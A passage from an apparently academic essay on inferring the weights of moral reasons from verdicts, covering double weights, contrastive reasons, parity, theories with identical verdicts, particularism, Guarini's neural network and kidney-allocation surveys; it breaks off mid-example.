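Each permission also carries less information. Under single weights, the verdict that the passer-by may do either gives an equation, *b* = *c*, which fixes a ratio. Under double weights it gives two inequalities:

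*J*(burns) ≥ *R*(child) and *J*(child) ≥ *R*(burns)

The burns' justifying weight may equal the child's requiring weight or be a thousand times as large. Verdicts no longer yield equations, so the weight set is wider. But the inequalities are still linear, so linear programming can handle them, and a genetic algorithm can now reproduce a permission without hitting an exact number.

A less obvious gap appears when every training case sets a cost to the agent against a benefit to someone else. The costs' justifying weights are then compared only with the benefits' requiring weights, and the costs' requiring weights only with the benefits' justifying weights, so there are two separate scales with no common unit. Dividing the burns' justifying weight and the child's requiring weight by 100 gives the burns a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 5, and the child a justifying weight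 of 100 and a requiring weight of 1. The passer-by may still stand by if up to five children are in danger, must still save six, and still may not go in for the hat. But the burns justified far more than they required before the division, and afterwards their two weights are equal and the child's are not, so a learner cannot tell from verdicts of this kind which reason has unequal weights.

A third consideration that competes with both of the others can connect the scales. Tucker takes an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Someone who has already done a fair amount for charity may spend $17,000 on a car, although the same money would save about five lives through a malaria charity. It is also permitted, Tucker thinks, to beat up an innocent man called Jerry if that is the only way to save five people. But nobody may beat up Jerry to get a car. In order, these verdicts imply:

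- *J*(car) ≥ *R*(five lives)
- *J*(five lives) ≥ *R*(Jerry's right)
- *R*(Jerry's right) > *J*(car)

Together they give

*J*(five lives) ≥ *R*(Jerry's right) > *J*(car) ≥ *R*(five lives)

so saving five lives has more justifying than requiring weight. Tucker's illustrative figures are 500 and 250 for the lives, 400 and 400 for Jerry's right, and 300 and 0 for the car. If he is right, it was a mistake to give the child's life 100 of each. Other defenders of double weights reject this conclusion about altruistic reasons, and anyone who thinks it wrong to beat up Jerry even to save five people can reject the second inequality. Still, the example shows that bare verdicts can reveal a difference between a reason's two weights.

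### The promise at the café

The philosopher Frances Kamm added a third option to the rescue. The passer-by has promised to meet a friend at a café, and can now stand by, save the child and suffer the burns, or go to the café. Taken two at a time, the options seem to compare as follows:

- Standing by or saving the child: both permitted.
- Saving the child or going to the café: both permitted, because nobody has to suffer severe burns.
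- Standing by or going to the café: going to the café is required, since there is no excuse for breaking the promise just to watch.

No fixed single score for each option can reproduce these verdicts. Let the scores be *s* for standing by, *v* for saving the child and *k* for keeping the promise. The first verdict requires *s* = *v* and the second requires *v* = *k*, so *s* = *k*. The third requires *k* > *s*, which contradicts this. The proof doesn't depend on which reasons go into the scores, so adding reasons or modifiers to the graph will not help if each option still gets a single total.

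Double weights don't solve the problem by themselves either. If avoiding the burns always gives standing by a justifying weight of 500, a promise worth 25 cannot make standing by wrong. But standing by avoids the burns only in comparison with the rescue. Going to the café avoids them too, so they are no reason to stand by instead. A reason is called contrastive if its weight for an option depends on the alternative, or if it applies only against some alternatives.

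With a promise worth 25 of each kind, the three comparisons come out correctly. Each cell gives justifying weight, then requiring weight.

| Comparison | First option | Second option | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by or rescue | 500, 5 | 100, 100 | Both permitted |
| Café or rescue | 525, 30 | 100, 100 | Both permitted |
| Café or standing by | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | Café required |

When all three options are available, standing by loses to the café and is forbidden, while the other two remain permitted. Contrastive reasons with single weights would not be enough, because the burns' 500 would outweigh the child's 100 and the passer-by would have to stand by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the case can be plausibly explained without contrastive reasons.

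### When weights carry over to other choices

If a reason's weight could change with every alternative, a learner would be in serious trouble. A reason for one of ten options might have nine different pairs of weights, one for each rival, and a verdict about one choice would be no evidence about the next. Yu and colleagues, who turned Tucker's theory into a formal model of argumentation, state two conditions that prevent this:

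- **Reason independence:** the reasons for an option are the same whatever it is compared with.
- **Weight independence:** a reason that appears in several comparisons has the same two weights in each.

Together, these conditions give each option a fixed justifying total and a fixed requiring total that a learner can reuse across sets of options. They also guarantee that some option is permitted if every reason's justifying and requiring weights are equal, or if every reason has more justifying than requiring weight. Without these conditions, each of three options could lose to another, so that none is permitted.

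Yu and colleagues' results also give a way to check the conditions against the verdicts. If option *z* forbids *y* but not *x*, then *x* must have a larger justifying total than *y*. A learner can collect these rankings from the verdicts, and if they form a circle, at least one condition fails.

They do form a circle in a case with four options. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* (2021), combines Kamm's case with one by the philosopher Joe Horton, in which the rescuer can save either one person or two at the same personal cost. In a choice between saving one and saving two, saving two is required. Keeping the promise is required over standing by. In each of the other four pairs, both options are permitted. If the totals were fixed, then

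*R*(café) > *J*(standing by) ≥ *R*(saving two) > *J*(saving one) ≥ *R*(café)

so the café's requiring weight would be greater than itself. The philosophers Garrett Cullity and Wlodek Rabinowicz have used a contradiction of this form as an objection to double weights. Tucker replies that a reason for an option is a way in which it is better than a particular alternative. Saving one child is in no way better than saving that child and another, so in that comparison it has no justifying weight at all.

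On this reply, reason independence fails but weight independence holds. The burns have the same weights wherever they count, though they don't count in every comparison. Yu and colleagues define a condition that fits this reply, called ground independence, under which a fact that supports both options doesn't count. For the café case, a designer would list the burns avoided under both standing by and the café, the promise under the café alone, and the child's life under the rescue. Crossing out shared entries before each comparison yields the weights in the table. Three facts with two weights each are enough for every pair, and adding a second child covers Muñoz's four-option case.

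With single weights, a shared reason adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't need to be crossed out, but with double weights, leaving it in can change the verdict. If each life had a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 50, as in Tucker's later examples, saving one child would have a justifying weight of 100, and saving two would have a requiring weight of 100. The rule would then allow the rescuer to leave the second child behind.

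Real judgements may not satisfy weight independence. In an invented custody case, Yu and colleagues give a child's bond with the father a justifying weight of 7 when the alternative is custody for the mother, but 5 when the alternative is shared custody. A learner could not transfer a weight from one comparison to the other without knowing why it changed.

### Parity as a margin

Ruth Chang keeps a single weight for each reason but adds a way for weights to compare. She argues that one reason can be heavier than another, lighter, equal, or on a par with it. Parity is like an imprecise equality that small improvements don't normally upset. If a career in philosophy is on a par with a career in law, an extra $100 a year for the philosopher will not make philosophy the better choice. Both options are permitted when the reasons for them are on a par, so adding the dog to the rescue need not change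 which options are permitted.

The simplest way to fit this idea is to add a margin *m* and permit an option unless some alternative outweighs it by more than *m*. "Both permitted" then means the totals differ by at most *m*. This adds only one unknown, whereas double weights add one for every reason.

For the rescue, a margin can match the double weights exactly. If the burns have a single weight of 252.5 and *m* is 247.5, both options are permitted when the rescue is worth anything from 5 to 500, as before. But in Maria's case the weights are 100 and 25, and the difference of 75 is well within the margin, so she would be permitted to let the child drown. The margin would have to be below 75 to require her to help.

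The four-option case is worse for a fixed margin, because no choice of numbers gives the right verdicts. Under a fixed margin *m*, an option with score *x* behaves like one with a fixed justifying total of *x* + *m* and a fixed requiring total of *x*, and the contradiction above rules out all fixed totals. The margin therefore has to vary, shrinking to zero when one option offers everything the other does and more, and widening when different kinds of good are at stake. Parity as Chang describes it allows this, since saving five lives may be on a par with respecting someone's rights, and so may saving six, although saving six is better than saving five. But a learner would have to estimate a margin for each kind of trade-off, so using margins would no longer reduce the number of unknowns by much.

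Philosophers who favour double weights object to a single scale for a different reason. They hold that people are permitted to favour themselves, even by choosing a plainly worse option. Saving the child is better than standing by, so on a single scale the reasons for it are presumably heavier and standing by is forbidden. Treating the two options as on a par would avoid this result, but then the rescue would be no better than standing by and could not go beyond the call of duty. Dorsey avoids the problem by accepting that standing by is morally forbidden and looking for another sense in which it is permissible.

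However, I see no way to derive this objection from labels that only mark options as permitted or forbidden. The margin and the double weights gave the same verdicts for the rescue, even though the burns counted for two and a half times as much as the child's life under the margin. A learner would need to be told which option is better.

### Objections to double weights

Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons with more justifying than requiring weight would let people switch arbitrarily between options. On the numbers above, the passer-by may refuse to suffer severe burns to save a child, then a minute later accept equally severe burns to save a toy worth 6. Gert and Tucker have both replied to Tenenbaum. One possible answer is to assess the two choices together. Someone who knows that both are coming can compare saving only the toy with saving only the child. The burns are the same in both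 plans, so they don't favor either one, and the child's requiring weight of 100 then rules out saving only the toy. This doesn't help if the second fire is a surprise. Some freedom to switch also seems to be part of having two permitted options, whatever makes them permitted.

Justin Snedegar, like Matthew Bedke before him, worries that the two weights don't explain well what someone ought to do, in the sense of which option is best. Both weights are defined by their effect on what is permitted, but the passer-by ought to save the child even though doing so isn't required. Muñoz suggests ranking options by requiring weight, which puts the rescue ahead of standing by, 100 to 5. A forbidden act can then be better than a permitted one. If the passer-by could save two children while suffering the same burns, saving only one would be wrong but still better than saving neither, which is permitted.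 Muñoz accepts this, because being wrong and being worse depend on different things.

Other philosophers, including Tucker, add a third weight to rank the options. This weight would be a third unknown for every reason, and no number of ordinary verdicts could reveal it, because it doesn't affect which options are permitted.

Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*), rejects the distinction. He argues that one cannot define a reason's weight by the conditions under which an act has some overall status, and that existing rules for combining the two weights lead to "wildly implausible" verdicts. The second argument matters more to someone who only wants numbers that predict verdicts, and held-out cases can test it. Single weights are a special case of double ones, so the best-fitting double weights will always match the training verdicts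 at least as well. The extra weights are worth having only if they improve predictions for new cases. Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments can't show whether they do, because the program that generated the verdicts gave each reason only one weight.

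## Different moralities behind the same verdicts

Even if every training verdict is correct and the fitted weights reproduce them all, the weights may misdescribe the morality behind the verdicts. In Tucker's case of the wife and the two strangers, the man is permitted to save his wife whether the marriage is a separate reason to save her or an amplifier of another reason, so a learner needs other verdicts to choose between the two accounts.

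Suppose the wife and each of *n* strangers would receive a benefit of the same weight, *s*. The strangers' side then weighs *n* × *s*. The wife's side weighs *s* + *m* if the marriage is a separate reason of weight *m*, or *k* × *s* if the marriage is an amplifier that multiplies the weight of her benefit by *k*.

If each life has a weight of 1,000 and the man may save his wife rather than two strangers, then *m* is at least 1,000 on the first account and *k* is at least 2 on the second. If the expert also judges that he must save the strangers when there are five of them, then *m* is less than 4,000 and *k* is less than 5. Many values fit both verdicts, such as *m* = 2,000 and *k* = 3.

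The accounts disagree when the stakes are small. Suppose the man can relieve either his wife's headache or the equally bad headaches of five strangers, and that relieving each headache has a weight of 1.

| Choice | Strangers | Wife, if the marriage is a reason | Wife, if the marriage is an amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life or two lives | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Her life or five lives | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
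| Her headache or five headaches | 5 | 2,001 | 3 |

He must treat his wife if the marriage is a separate reason, and the strangers if it is an amplifier. This holds for every *m* and *k* that fit the first two verdicts, so a verdict requiring one of these choices would refute the account that requires the other. A verdict that he may do either would refute both accounts, at least if each reason has only one weight.

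The first account looks silly here because it puts one headache ahead of a thousand, but its defender can revise it. Tucker describes the separate reason as a concern to save the marriage, which would end with the wife's death but will survive her headache. On this version, the marriage adds nothing in the headache case, so the man must treat the five strangers, which is also the verdict on the amplifier account. The two accounts would again give different verdicts if there were two strangers. The strangers' headaches outweigh the wife's by 2 to 1 if the marriage adds nothing, but hers outweighs theirs by 3 to 2 if the marriage triples its weight.

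A second revision is consistent with every verdict. It treats the marriage as a separate reason whose weight is always twice that of the benefit at stake, so the wife's side weighs *s* + 2*s* = 3*s*, exactly as on the amplifier account. In a normative graph, where each fact has a fixed default weight, this revision needs a new reason for each kind of benefit, such as saving her life, relieving her headache or treating her broken leg. The amplifier account needs only one number for all of them. If ten fitted reasons all turned out to weigh twice as much as the benefits they accompany, an amplifier would explain what would otherwise be a coincidence. That is a good argument for the amplifier, but it rests on simplicity, because both accounts give the same verdicts.

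The headache case also assumes that amplifiers multiply. Under the additive formula, an amplifier of weight 2,000 raises the headache from 1 to 2,001, just as a separate reason would. Distinguishing the two would require the expert's verdict on a case in which something undercuts the amplified reason. If the wife refuses the painkiller, and her refusal undercuts the reason to treat her, the amplifier adds nothing, while a separate reason would keep its weight of 2,000 unless the refusal undercut it too.

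### Theories with identical verdicts

Whole moral theories can differ in the same way. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permitted if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. The weighing need not involve numbers, so the framework covers normative graphs and much else. Two theories can give the same verdict in every case and still differ in which properties matter or how they are weighed.

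Ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, has two versions that agree about every possible choice. In the first, different facts matter for different people, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's when Bob is. In the second, the same fact matters for everyone, namely the chooser's own welfare. Dietrich and List classify the first as relativist, because what matters varies with the situation, and the second as universalist. They prove that every relativist theory in their framework has a universalist counterpart with the same verdicts, so a learner could not distinguish the two from verdicts alone, however many it had.

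Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely agree on what to do, and compared them to climbers going up the same mountain from different sides. Douglas Portmore holds that theories with the same verdicts can still be distinct, because a moral theory is supposed to explain what makes acts right. Jamie Dreier thinks the choice between such theories matters little. Dietrich and List compare this dispute to one about scientific theories that explain the same observations by different unobservable causes. Instrumentalists care only whether a theory fits the observations, while realists think at most one of the rivals can be true. A person can be an instrumentalist about weights if they only want a machine to give the right verdicts, but not if they want it to give the right justification.

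### What a fitted model can refute

A theory fails if no weights for its list of reasons reproduce the verdicts. If Ross was right that one must keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, the utilitarian who counts only that good is wrong. But a consequentialist could count a broken promise as a bad consequence, give it the same weight Ross gives the promise, and reach the same verdicts. The fitted weight shows that breaking a promise counts against an act, but not whether it counts as a breach of duty or as a bad result.

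Portmore and Dreier think this strategy works for every plausible moral theory. A case by the philosopher Bernard Williams shows its difficulties. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if Jim, a passer-by, kills the tenth. A theory that minimises deaths requires Jim to accept. Someone who judges that he must refuse can't restate this verdict by counting killings as bad consequences, because refusing leads to ten killings and accepting leads to only one. The bad consequence has to be that *the chooser* kills. Portmore and Dreier still call such a theory consequentialist, but Dietrich and List do not, because whether an outcome has this property depends on who is choosing.

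Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories can't be restated as consequentialism. One example, which he and Dreier both discuss, is a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the welfare of every alternative. Suppose three options would produce 100, 85 and 70 units. The theory permits either option in a choice between 100 and 85, or between 85 and 70, but it forbids 70 when the alternative is 100. If permitted options must be equally good, all three would have to be equally good, yet 100 would also have to be better than 70.

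In Amartya Sen's example from table manners, a host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small piece of cake. Taking the largest would be greedy, so the guest may take either of the others. If the host offers only the medium and small pieces, the medium one is now the largest, and the guest must take the small one. In the first verdict the medium and small pieces rank equally, and in the second the small one ranks higher, so no single ranking of the pieces gives both verdicts. A normative graph can give both by including a reason against taking the largest piece on offer. With any positive weight, that reason counts against the large piece in the first choice and the medium piece in the second.

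A consequentialist could say that taking the medium piece when a larger one is available is a different option from taking it when it is the largest. But if every option's description includes the whole situation, no option ever occurs twice, and any set of verdicts will fit some ranking. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking merely restates the verdicts. A computer that learned such a ranking would have memorised its training cases and could predict nothing about new ones.

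The same restraint applies to reasons-based models. Suppose one can cure a young person of a terminal illness (5,000 units of welfare), save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment (10,000 units), or save several billion from a very slight one (15,000 units). In examples inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, the second option beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment. No fixed scores for the three options can produce all these verdicts. Dietrich and List account for them by adding disrespect as a further property, which the third option has only when curing the dying person is an alternative. In a graph, a reason against disrespect weighing more than 10,000 would produce the same verdicts.

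The circle therefore refutes the theory that only total welfare matters, but not the idea that reasons have weights. If designers may add any property, including "being this option in this situation", no verdicts could refute a reasons-based model. A failure to fit is informative only if the designers decided beforehand what may count as a reason. A successful fit is less informative, because it doesn't rule out other theories that give the same verdicts. Alcaraz and colleagues' four combination formulas could also predict one another's verdicts well after refitting, although each describes modifiers differently.

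### Working backwards from verdicts to weights

Tucker calls the inference from verdicts to weights "reverse engineering." He thinks it is reasonable because people usually have clearer intuitions about whether an act is permissible than about how much a reason weighs. Dalia Drai had argued in 2018 that holists cannot assign default weights in a principled way. Part of her argument is that a holist could escape any counterexample by inventing modifiers.

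She also thinks the method makes the weights useless, because weights that people learn from their verdicts can't explain how they reached those verdicts. Tucker agrees that the weights can't explain this, but denies that it is a problem. A physicist can see a table without first detecting its electrons, even though the particles explain why the table is there. Likewise, someone can see that telling the truth is permissible before working out which weights make it so. This answer suits machine learning well. The process isn't circular, because the experts reach the training verdicts without using the weights, and the computer then uses the weights for new cases that have no verdict yet.

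Drai further doubts that we understand what a default weight is, since we have no direct access to one. Tucker again replies by comparing default weights to electrons, which nobody observes individually and directly. Physicists understand what electrons are through their role in a theory, and infer their behavior from things like lightning. A default weight also has a role in a theory, which is to help determine verdicts across a wide range of cases.

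The headache case partly supports Tucker. Verdicts about saving lives led to opposite predictions about headaches, and an expert could show that one was wrong, as in an ordinary scientific test. But no verdict could distinguish the amplifier from a reason that grows with the stakes. Tucker offers his argument from the husband's motives as a model of good reverse engineering. His defence of reverse engineering is therefore stronger for a philosopher, who can draw on motives and feelings, than for a computer that has only labelled cases.

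Drai's remaining objection is that we can't compare default weights. She argues that the only way to compare two considerations is to put them side by side, which reveals only their final weights in that situation. Tucker answers that other comparisons are possible. He says that his wife's wellbeing gives him a weightier reason than it would if they had never met, and that a lot of pleasure intuitively has more default weight than a little. However, the first example compares final weights in two situations. The second does compare default weights, but it relies on direct intuition instead of inference from verdicts.

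Another version of the marriage example shows the difficulty. So far a life has had a default weight of 1,000, which marriage triples to 3,000. Suppose instead that the default weight is 3,000 and being a stranger is an attenuator that divides it by three. A wife's life still weighs 3,000 and a stranger's 1,000. Under the multiplicative formula, the two descriptions agree in every case, whatever other modifiers are present, because everyone the man might save either is his wife or is not. The verdicts therefore determine how much more her life counts for him, but not which of the two weights is the default.

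This makes no difference to a machine's behaviour, but it matters to an inspector who wants to know what a life weighs "in itself". *Turning on Default Reasons* raises a related doubt about particularists. If almost anything can be a reason in a suitable context, then a promise and the colour of someone's coat seem to have the same status. Some particularists answer that only the promise is a reason by default, but the paper argues that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or fails to solve the problem. For fitted graphs, it is sensible to report final weights in stated circumstances and to treat the choice of default as a convention unless there is evidence besides the verdicts.

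### If no finite list of circumstances is enough

Tucker's method assumes that only a limited range of circumstances can affect a reason's weight, which particularists deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as their forefather, because he said that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". If particularists are right, a weight that fits 200 cases may not fit the next, which may contain an unlisted circumstance that changes the weight.

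Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe how new information can reverse a verdict more than once. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. Fixed weights can produce both reversals, though they may look like evidence for particularism. If the promise weighs 25 and each life 100, the balance for breaking the promise is −25 at first and 75 once we know about the life saved. If three others died, it falls to −225.

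Jackson, Pettit and Smith base their argument against particularism on how people learn moral words. A child hears a limited number of acts called right or wrong, and can then apply the words to acts that nobody has discussed. This would be impossible, they argue, if right acts shared no pattern that could be described in non-moral terms, because the child would have nothing to learn. On their view, people call an act "right" because of what the act is like, so something about right acts must guide them. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and Predication Supervenience*, finds the argument unconvincing and concludes that this kind of particularism remains viable.

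A normative graph that predicted experts' verdicts on new, real cases would be some evidence of a pattern, at least in the area those cases came from. Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments can't provide such evidence, because a finite graph generated all their verdicts and so guaranteed a pattern. A pattern may also be learnable even if nobody could write it down. The particularist Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

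In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) objects that particularists no longer have a clear notion of what a reason is. He attributes to them the claims that any fact that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another, and that no finite formula combines the reasons in a case into a verdict. He compares this to a physics in which the force between two particles depends on all the others in a way no formula captures, and in which the forces on a particle add up in one arrangement but combine differently in another. It would then be hard to say what it meant for one particle to exert a force on another.

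He illustrates the point about combination with simple formulas. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the weights of two considerations, where a weight is positive if the consideration favors an act and negative if it counts against it. If *r*₁ is −3 and *r*₂ is 2, the first consideration is a reason against the act.

- *r*₁ + *r*₂ gives −1, so the first reason lowers the total, as it should.
- *r*₁³ + *r*₂ gives −25, and the first reason still lowers the total.
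- *r*₁² + *r*₂ gives 11, so a supposed reason against the act has made the case for it stronger.

If the formula multiplies two reasons, as in *r*₁ × *r*₂, a reason for an act may strengthen or weaken the case for it, depending on the sign of the other reason. Berker concludes that calling something a reason for an act makes sense only if the formula lets it count in favor of the act, and that people who deny there is a finite formula have no good grounds for assuming this.

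Particularists cannot define a reason as whatever would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant, because the same fact would then be a reason in every context, which they deny. They also cannot define it as something whose removal would weaken the case for the act. Dancy, for example, thinks friendship can be a reason to do someone a favour, even if doing it for a person who wasn't a friend would be better still.

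Normative graphs avoid this objection because their formula is fixed and their reasons never change sides. A fitted weight is meaningful only together with that formula. Particularists could give up their second claim, but Berker doubts that many would want to, since they would then have to join the search for the right way of combining reasons. He thinks it would fit their outlook better to say that the whole situation, rather than individual reasons, determines right and wrong. There would then be no weights to learn, though a computer might still learn the verdicts. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity discusses the milder view that some considerations change sides with the context and others never do.

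### A neural network on killing and letting die

Guarini (2013) ran an early test of Dancy's suggestion about neural networks. The network took as input short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences, and classified each act as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained it on the descriptions and verdicts of 59 cases, without giving it any moral principles, and tested it on 267 more.

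Some of the cases follow an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and uses the case to defend abortion after rape. In the training cases, letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was labeled permissible, but killing someone for the same purpose was labeled impermissible. Each kind had four training cases and 33 test cases, and the network classified all of them this way.

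Guarini then asked whether killing and escaping a burden contributed separately to these verdicts or only as an indivisible whole, as a strong form of holism holds. The network classified a bare description such as "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although its training had included no such descriptions. When Guarini replaced the killing with a meaningless item and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the act as permissible. This suggests that the two features contributed separately, killing towards an impermissible verdict and escaping a burden towards a permissible one.

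The network's internal values support the same reading. The network represented each case as 24 numbers, so Guarini could treat the cases as points in a space and measure their similarity by the distance between them. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards one end of the main dimension, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the other. By this measure, one case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

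Guarini's explanation is that escaping the burden outweighs killing when the network represents the case, but killing outweighs escaping the burden when it produces the verdict. The directions of the two reasons stay the same. He acknowledges that a different measure of distance might change this result. If he is right, even someone who can inspect every number in a network may not find one weight for killing that applies throughout.

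The experiment shows that learning without explicit principles can produce a result that people can describe in terms of reasons, but it doesn't refute particularism. The features may have made separate contributions because the training set was so orderly, with cases that combined a handful of phrases and verdicts that the researcher chose. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper on similar networks, questioned whether they support Dancy's view.

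Guarini defends a position between the extremes, based on whether a list of circumstances is short enough for a person to use in reasoning. The circumstances that cancel a reason might fit on such a list even if those that strengthen or weaken it do not. For example, planning seems to make a bank robber's killing worse, but in a just war of self-defence it may make killing less bad by keeping it within the laws of war. A graph could represent this with two modifiers, each undercut in the other kind of case, but only if its designer had thought of both. If there were no end to such exceptions, a learner could rely on the direction of each reason but not on its size. It would then have little more information than a graph with equal weights contains.

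## Weights fitted to the judgements of real people

Real moral questions have no answer key like the one in Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments, so a designer has to ask people, and a "known" verdict is the answer that somebody gave. Researchers have fitted weights to such answers in a few areas, most thoroughly for the question of which of two patients should receive a kidney. Most of their models are simpler than a normative graph, because they add up weighted features and have no modifiers or undercutters. But many of the difficulties the researchers met come from the people who judged the cases, so a graph would face them too.

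### Choosing between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors, and several countries use algorithms to decide who swaps with whom. More than one arrangement may achieve the maximum number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used ordinary people's moral judgements to break these ties.

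The researchers used a survey to choose their list of reasons, a task that Alcaraz and colleagues would leave to experts. The researchers asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and ten times as something to ignore, though the question had mentioned age as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependents came next with only 18 mentions in favour, so the researchers kept the top three.

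They then described eight imaginary patients, covering every combination of two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 choices. To turn these into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score. If the scores of patients A and B are *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, the probability that a participant chooses A is

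*P* = *p*ₐ / (*p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ)

This is the logistic formula in another form, with each score equal to the exponential of an option's total.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
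| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Participants held heavy drinking against a patient more than a past cancer, and being 70 more than either. The scores depend on how many people chose each patient, so they reflect agreement as well as importance. The first patient's score is four times the second's, but this doesn't show that the first patient matters four times as much. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much to society. If all 289 participants had thought the first patient very slightly preferable to the second, the model would have given the two patients vastly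 different scores.

The table contains a hint of this problem. Cancer alone lowers the score to 0.236 and heavy drinking alone lowers it to 0.103. If the two drawbacks acted independently, a young patient with both would score 0.236 × 0.103 = 0.024, but the fitted score is 0.036. The other combinations also score higher than the product of their separate scores. This may be because the first patient is at least as well placed as every other on all three attributes. People with very different weights can agree on favouring such a patient, which makes any single drawback look more serious than it is.

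Freedman and colleagues had similar doubts about the size of the gaps, so they tested whether it mattered. In a simulated exchange, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of each type of patient, whereas the version with fitted scores matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. The ranking alone made a difference, partly because they used the scores only to break ties. Participants had never compared two patients of one type with three of another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to let the scores decide such cases. A policy that weighed the number of transplants against who received them would need more than a ranking.

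### How often people reverse their own verdicts

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people some questions repeatedly. Participants made 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated six comparisons, with the patients and their attributes rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies and analysed only participants who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

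In the second study, more than 99 per cent of answers to the three easy repeated comparisons favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. On the three controversial comparisons, the average participant chose their usual patient only 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent. Careless clicking is an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one comparison.

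Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people were less consistent when the two patients' totals were close, as the logistic formula predicts. This is a difficulty for a learner, because the answers in close cases are the least reliable but are also the ones that show where a person's judgement switches from one patient to the other.

Some reversals may not be errors. The survey made people pick one patient, so anyone who thought it permissible to give the kidney to either had no way to say so. Such a person might choose one patient one day and the other the next without changing their mind. The researcher would then have two contradictory labels for a case in which both options are permitted.

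Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the roughly 74 per cent for models of two different people. Models of a simulated judge who followed a fixed rule agreed on 88 per cent, so fitting each model to only 60 answers explains much, but not all, of the disagreement between sessions.

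A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. Reversals were more common when a comparison was harder and when a person took more attributes into account. Reversals also made people harder to predict. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the error rate of one type of individual model was 16 percentage points higher than for people stable in both.

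Some participants gradually came to rely more on the attribute they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, or making the choices may have helped them work out what they thought. A designer should prefer the weights from their first session if they were tired, and those from their last if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

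### What a weighted sum leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), asking them to explain aloud how they would choose between kidney patients. Many said they had been doing something close to assigning weights to features, but they could give only relative weights, such as one feature mattering more than another. Four changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

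Half of the interviewees applied thresholds or otherwise did not treat an attribute as a simple quantity. One thought that losing a parent was so terrible for a child that it made little difference whether a patient had one child or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had been told that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two said that dependents mattered only if they were young. A model that multiplies each attribute, such as the number of children, by a fixed weight will misrepresent all of these people.

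A normative graph can represent several of these views. It could include "has at least one child" as a single fact, with the children's youth as an amplifier. With the additive formula, the designer could give dependents a default weight of zero, so that they count only when young.

Other rules are harder to represent. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than three years, and consider three patients:

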